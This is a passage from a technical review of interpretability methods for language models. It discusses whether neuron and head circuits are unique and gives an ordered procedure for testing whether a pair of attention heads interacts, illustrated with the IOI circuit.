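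Later papers accept that circuits aren't unique but disagree about how much this matters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studies the question in pre-trained language models from three families. It tests every subset of groups of neurons that supposedly carry a behaviour, to find how many of the neurons are necessary and whether separate parts of a group can each produce the behaviour. It also reports that zero ablation and resampling disagree completely about the same neurons, so an experimenter who used only one method could report a set that fails under the other.

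*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) considers cases where someone submits a circuit as evidence, but other reasonable choices of analysis would have produced a different one. It tested whether its own alternative circuits were different descriptions of the same function and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. It also discusses a study that kept the task fixed, varied the input statistics, and found structurally different circuits that implemented the same computation. Finding two different circuits therefore doesn't show whether they are functionally equivalent.

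This uncertainty matters less for a claim about two heads than for a claim about a whole circuit, because path patching from head A to head B in the full model doesn't require choosing a circuit first. If B uses A's output in the full model, that stays true whichever other heads the experimenter includes in the circuit. It remains uncertain whether a circuit for the task has to contain both heads.

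### An ordered procedure for one super-additive pair

Suppose a search finds that ablating two heads, A and B, together does more damage than the sum of ablating each alone. It makes sense to start with the quickest tests, since many pairs will fail them.

1. Repeat the four runs on new prompts, save the logits, and plot the interaction for each prompt. If it disappears, the search probably picked out noise. If it comes from a few prompts, the claim should cover only those.
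2. Check whether the changes in the logits add. If they do, the output measure created the interaction and there is nothing left to explain.
3. Repeat the runs with other replacement values, including real activations from other prompts, and with the normalisation divisors held fixed. If the sign changes, the ablation method may be responsible.
4. Compare the heads' separate damages, and check how each head's direct contribution to the logits changes when the other is ablated. Negative damage from one head suggests suppression. Small separate damages, with a contribution that grows when the other head is gone, suggest a backup. If neither contribution changes, hold the other heads at their intact outputs to find out whether one of them produces the interaction.
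5. Measure the interaction on unrelated tasks, with matched pairs for comparison. If G-like heads that serve every task are involved, the interaction will show up there too, and it can't support a claim about a circuit specific to the first task.
6. If A comes before B, use path patching to test whether B uses A's output in the intact model. If they share a layer, or if path patching finds nothing, look for a later component where the effects of changing A and B don't add, and check that the answer depends on it. Keep the changes within the range that ordinary prompts produce, so that a head that responds only to severe damage doesn't count. If no such component turns up, the heads may simply be substitutes.
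7. State what information the heads carry and test it with interchange interventions. If the answer changes to the one the algorithm predicts, explanations based only on general damage become unlikely. If it changes in some other way, the heads may be connected but the description is wrong.
8. Add the pair to a proposed circuit, and compare the circuit with the model after removing A, B, both, and sets of other heads. Then search for rival circuits with a different method. If a circuit without the pair passes equally well, the pair's place in the circuit is still open, even if step 6 showed that the heads compute something jointly.

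In the IOI circuit, for example, Erramilli found an interaction between the name movers and the suppressing heads in the logit difference, with both zero and mean ablation under eight prompt conditions. Removing the suppressing heads improves the score, which suggests suppression under step 4. Step 5 would probably show that head 10.7 isn't specific to IOI, since McDougall and colleagues describe it as lowering the logits of tokens that the model is already about to predict. That result would limit the claim about an IOI circuit but would not affect the claim that the heads compute jointly.

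For step 6, Ahmad and colleagues found that 10.7's contribution changes as the output of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 varies within its normal range. They also nearly carried out step 7, because their strongest dose replaces these name movers' outputs with those from a sentence with the names swapped. Recording whether 10.7 then attends to "John" and lowers that name's logit would directly test whether the name movers' output determines which name 10.7 suppresses. The evidence is weakest for step 8, because the greedy search has already found sets of heads whose removal affects the IOI circuit and the full model very differently.
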